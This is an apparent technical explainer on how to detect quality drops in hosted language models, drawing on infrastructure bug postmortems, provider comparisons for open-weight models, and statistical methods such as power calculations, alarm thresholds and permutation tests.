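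### Serving faults that looked like a worse model

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic traced the problem to three faults in its infrastructure. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises them, and *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial restatement of the company's report, gives more technical detail.

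| Fault | Effect | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Sent requests to servers set up for much longer inputs | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Misconfigured servers | Put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or syntax errors into code | Some requests to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, for up to nine days |
| Compiler bug | Sometimes removed the most likely token from the candidates | Some requests to Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, and probably to other models |

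The compiler bug involved the same rounding differences that cause near-ties to flip, but its effects were worse. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so different steps could rank different tokens as most likely. A fast, approximate method for finding the top tokens also returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. This second problem stayed hidden until engineers removed an earlier workaround. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could fail once and succeed on the next attempt, so re-running a failed example was a poor way to confirm the fault.

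Anthropic's evaluations missed the deterioration, partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes", the company says in a passage quoted by Willison (2025). It adds that its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, when a routine load-balancing change sent more requests to the wrong servers, but Anthropic had no clear way to connect user reports with recent changes.

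A simple calculation suggests another reason. If a fault affects only some requests,

drop in score = share of requests affected × drop in accuracy on those requests

Suppose the routing error lowered accuracy by 10 points on the requests it affected, an invented figure, and single benchmark runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The formula for the number of runs then gives:

| Share of requests affected | Drop in the overall score | Runs needed before and after, for 80% power |
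|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.08 points | About 5,500 |
| 16% | 1.6 points | 14 |
| 100% | 10 points | 1 |

An average score is therefore very insensitive to a fault that affects one request in a hundred. Such a fault can still harm individual users a lot, because the routing was "sticky" and tended to send follow-up messages to the same wrong server. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. An agent could spend a whole task on the wrong server while the next task ran normally, so failures would cluster more than the independent-error formula assumes.

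Anthropic now runs quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also developed evaluations that more reliably tell working implementations from broken ones, and added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its coding agent, in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) reports no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. Engineers linked user reports to the hardware that had handled each conversation, ran evaluations on every type of hardware, and checked whether users' return rates varied with the hardware, software version or time of day. Some older machines gave slightly worse results, and the engineers removed them. A separate bug, which made the model switch languages mid-answer, affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team also found that summarising a long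 conversation several times made the agent less accurate, and that users were relying on this feature more often. Some of the decline users noticed may therefore have come from changes in how they used the product.

In spring 2026, a third investigation found the cause outside the model service altogether. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding product and related tools, none of which affected the API:

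- On March 4, the default reasoning effort went from high to medium.
- On March 26, a bug began deleting the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for over an hour.
- On April 16, a new instruction told the model to keep its text short.

A benchmark run through the API would have missed all three. Even a benchmark run in Claude Code could easily have missed the second, because an automated test rarely pauses for an hour in the middle of a task. Anthropic's own evaluations didn't reproduce the problems at first. Anthropic had tested the new instruction for several weeks and found no loss, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop.

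### The same open weights from different providers

Open-weight models allow a more direct test of a service, because several companies offer what should be the same model. Epoch AI ran seven model set-ups, including GLM-4.6, two Kimi K2 models and gpt-oss 120B at three reasoning levels, on GPQA-Diamond. It changed only the provider and averaged four runs for each. Scores differed between providers for every model, by varying amounts.

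Many of the errors came from how requests were handled rather than from the weights. Some providers rejected requests because too many had arrived at once, and Epoch counted a request as a wrong answer if it still failed after several attempts. Others returned empty replies or cut replies off below the token limit they advertised. gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens to complete this benchmark properly, and some providers didn't allow that many. In one case, OpenRouter failed to pass the reasoning-effort setting to Amazon Bedrock, so low, medium and high effort all performed the same.

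Providers had more trouble with GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than with the established Qwen3. New models often have serving bugs at release that providers later fix, so a model's score may rise over the following months even though its weights stay the same. Evaluators also most want to publish results during those months.

Four runs are too few to rank providers with similar scores. For a model with 75% accuracy on 198 questions, the standard deviation of a single run's score could be as high as 3.1 points. The gap between two four-run averages would then have a standard error of 2.2 points, so gaps below about four points could be due to chance. Counting errors by type is more informative, since a provider that returns 20 empty replies is clearly faulty, whatever its average score.

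The API format a program uses to reach a model can also affect the model's score. Epoch notes that MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a customer-service test for agents, between its own API format and OpenAI's widely used format.

### Repeating a fixed set of questions

The simplest way to monitor an API is to send it the same questions on a schedule. *ChatLog* (2023) did this with ChatGPT, both monthly and daily, using questions from 21 benchmarks. Frequent tests can show when a change happened, which a comparison of two versions can't.

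Frequent re-runs create many chances for a false alarm. If a team tests a service daily and raises an alarm whenever the score differs from its normal average at the 5% significance level, it will get about 18 false alarms a year from a service that never changes. Raising the alarm threshold from 1.96 to 3 standard deviations reduces this to about one a year, assuming the team has measured the normal average precisely.

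The stricter limit makes real changes harder to detect. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the limit is 4.5 points, so a real two-point drop would trigger the alarm on only about 5% of days. Averaging seven daily runs lowers the limit to 1.7 points, and the same drop would then trigger the alarm in about 70% of weeks.

Weekly averages don't help detect short faults. On August 14, 2026, some requests to GPT-5.6 Terra returned incomplete or malformed replies for about 10.5 hours, according to IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026). A single short test at a random time that day would have had a 44% chance of falling within the incident. Small batches spread over the day would be more likely to detect such a fault, provided the team checks for obvious symptoms such as empty replies or text in the wrong language. If a fault affects 0.25% of sessions, the upper limit for the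 Codex language bug, a team would need about 1,200 independent sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The team can also count how many answers have changed, regardless of whether they are correct. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a survey of 1,506 opinion questions and found that 27% of its opinions differed between the March and June versions. As an identity control, they ran each version twice. Answers differed between the two runs on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so chance explains only a small part of the 27%.

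For two disagreement rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of questions needed for 80% power at the 5% level is

questions = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The formula assumes the two rates come from independent samples. About 50 questions are enough to distinguish 27% from 7%, but distinguishing 10% from 7% takes about 1,350. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* criticises earlier studies of drift, including this one, for not stating the resolution of their measurements.

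### More sensitive comparisons

With an open-weight model, the evaluator can run a reference copy and compare its replies with the provider's. Epoch cautions that detecting compressed weights or serving bugs this way requires a correctly configured copy, knowledge of the provider's inference engine, and access to settings such as the seed, which not every provider offers.

Without that knowledge, an evaluator comparing a provider's answers with those of a reference copy can wrongly conclude that the provider is serving another model. In the controlled tests by Pape and colleagues, Ollama and the transformers library gave different answers to 27.4% of GSM8K questions with the same R1-Qwen-7B weights. Running the reference copy on several engines would show how much disagreement to expect from correct weights.

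Another method compares the distribution of replies. Suppose an evaluator asks a model the same question 20 times in March and 20 times in June, and it always answers A or B. It answers A 14 times in March and 7 times in June. To test whether this difference could be chance, the evaluator pools the 40 answers, shuffles them into two groups of 20 many times, and counts how often the groups differ by at least as much as the March and June answers did. This happens in about 5.6% of shuffles, so the evidence that the model changed is weak. With 40 replies in each month and the same proportions, the figure would be below 0.5%.

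A larger test can add up the differences over many prompts and compare the total with totals from shuffled data. This test doesn't need an answer key, and it can include other features, such as reply length. On sensitive questions, GPT-4's average reply shrank from more than 600 characters in March 2023 to about 140 in June, a change that would be obvious in a small sample. However, shuffling is valid only if replies within each month are independent. If all 20 June requests reached the same faulty server, they are closer to one observation than to 20, so the evaluator should spread requests over several days and hours.

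Some services also return token probabilities, which contain more information than the chosen token. If the probability of C falls from 90% to 60%, greedy decoding still picks C, but the probabilities show the change. Fu and colleagues measure normal variation by calculating the standard deviation and range of each token's probability over repeated runs, using only the positions before the replies first differ.

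Suppose C's probability normally averages 60%, with a standard deviation of two percentage points between requests. The average of 20 requests has a standard error of about 0.45 points, so a shift to 63% would be clear after generating 20 tokens. A harmless engine upgrade might cause the same shift, so this method is better at detecting a change than at showing whether it matters. Fu and colleagues measured their variation on single GPUs and consider it a lower bound. A service that spreads a model over many GPUs will probably vary more, so a limit based on their figures would cause too many false alarms.

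### When the provider reports no change

A provider can be right that a hosted model hasn't changed even when repeated runs confirm that the model's score has fallen. Anthropic's 2025 faults lowered quality without any intended change to the models, and in 2026 its API worked normally while its coding product got worse. A provider may also be unaware of a fault because its own evaluations can miss it.

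The evaluator should first rule out a change on their own side by resending the saved requests unchanged and grading the old and new replies with the same code. They can also run a local open-weight model through the same harness. If its score has fallen too, the harness is the likely cause.

If only the hosted model has changed, the evaluator can test it through another company's cloud. Two of the three faults in 2025 did not affect third-party platforms, and the routing error affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock. A drop in scores on only one platform suggests a serving fault, while a drop on every platform is more consistent with new weights. A shared system prompt or software update could also lower scores everywhere, so the evaluator would need the provider's records to confirm the cause.

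A steady score doesn't mean the model is unchanged, either. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a medical licensing exam fell by only 0.8 points between its March and June 2023 versions, but 27.9% of its answers changed. An evaluator who tracked only average accuracy could have missed the version change.
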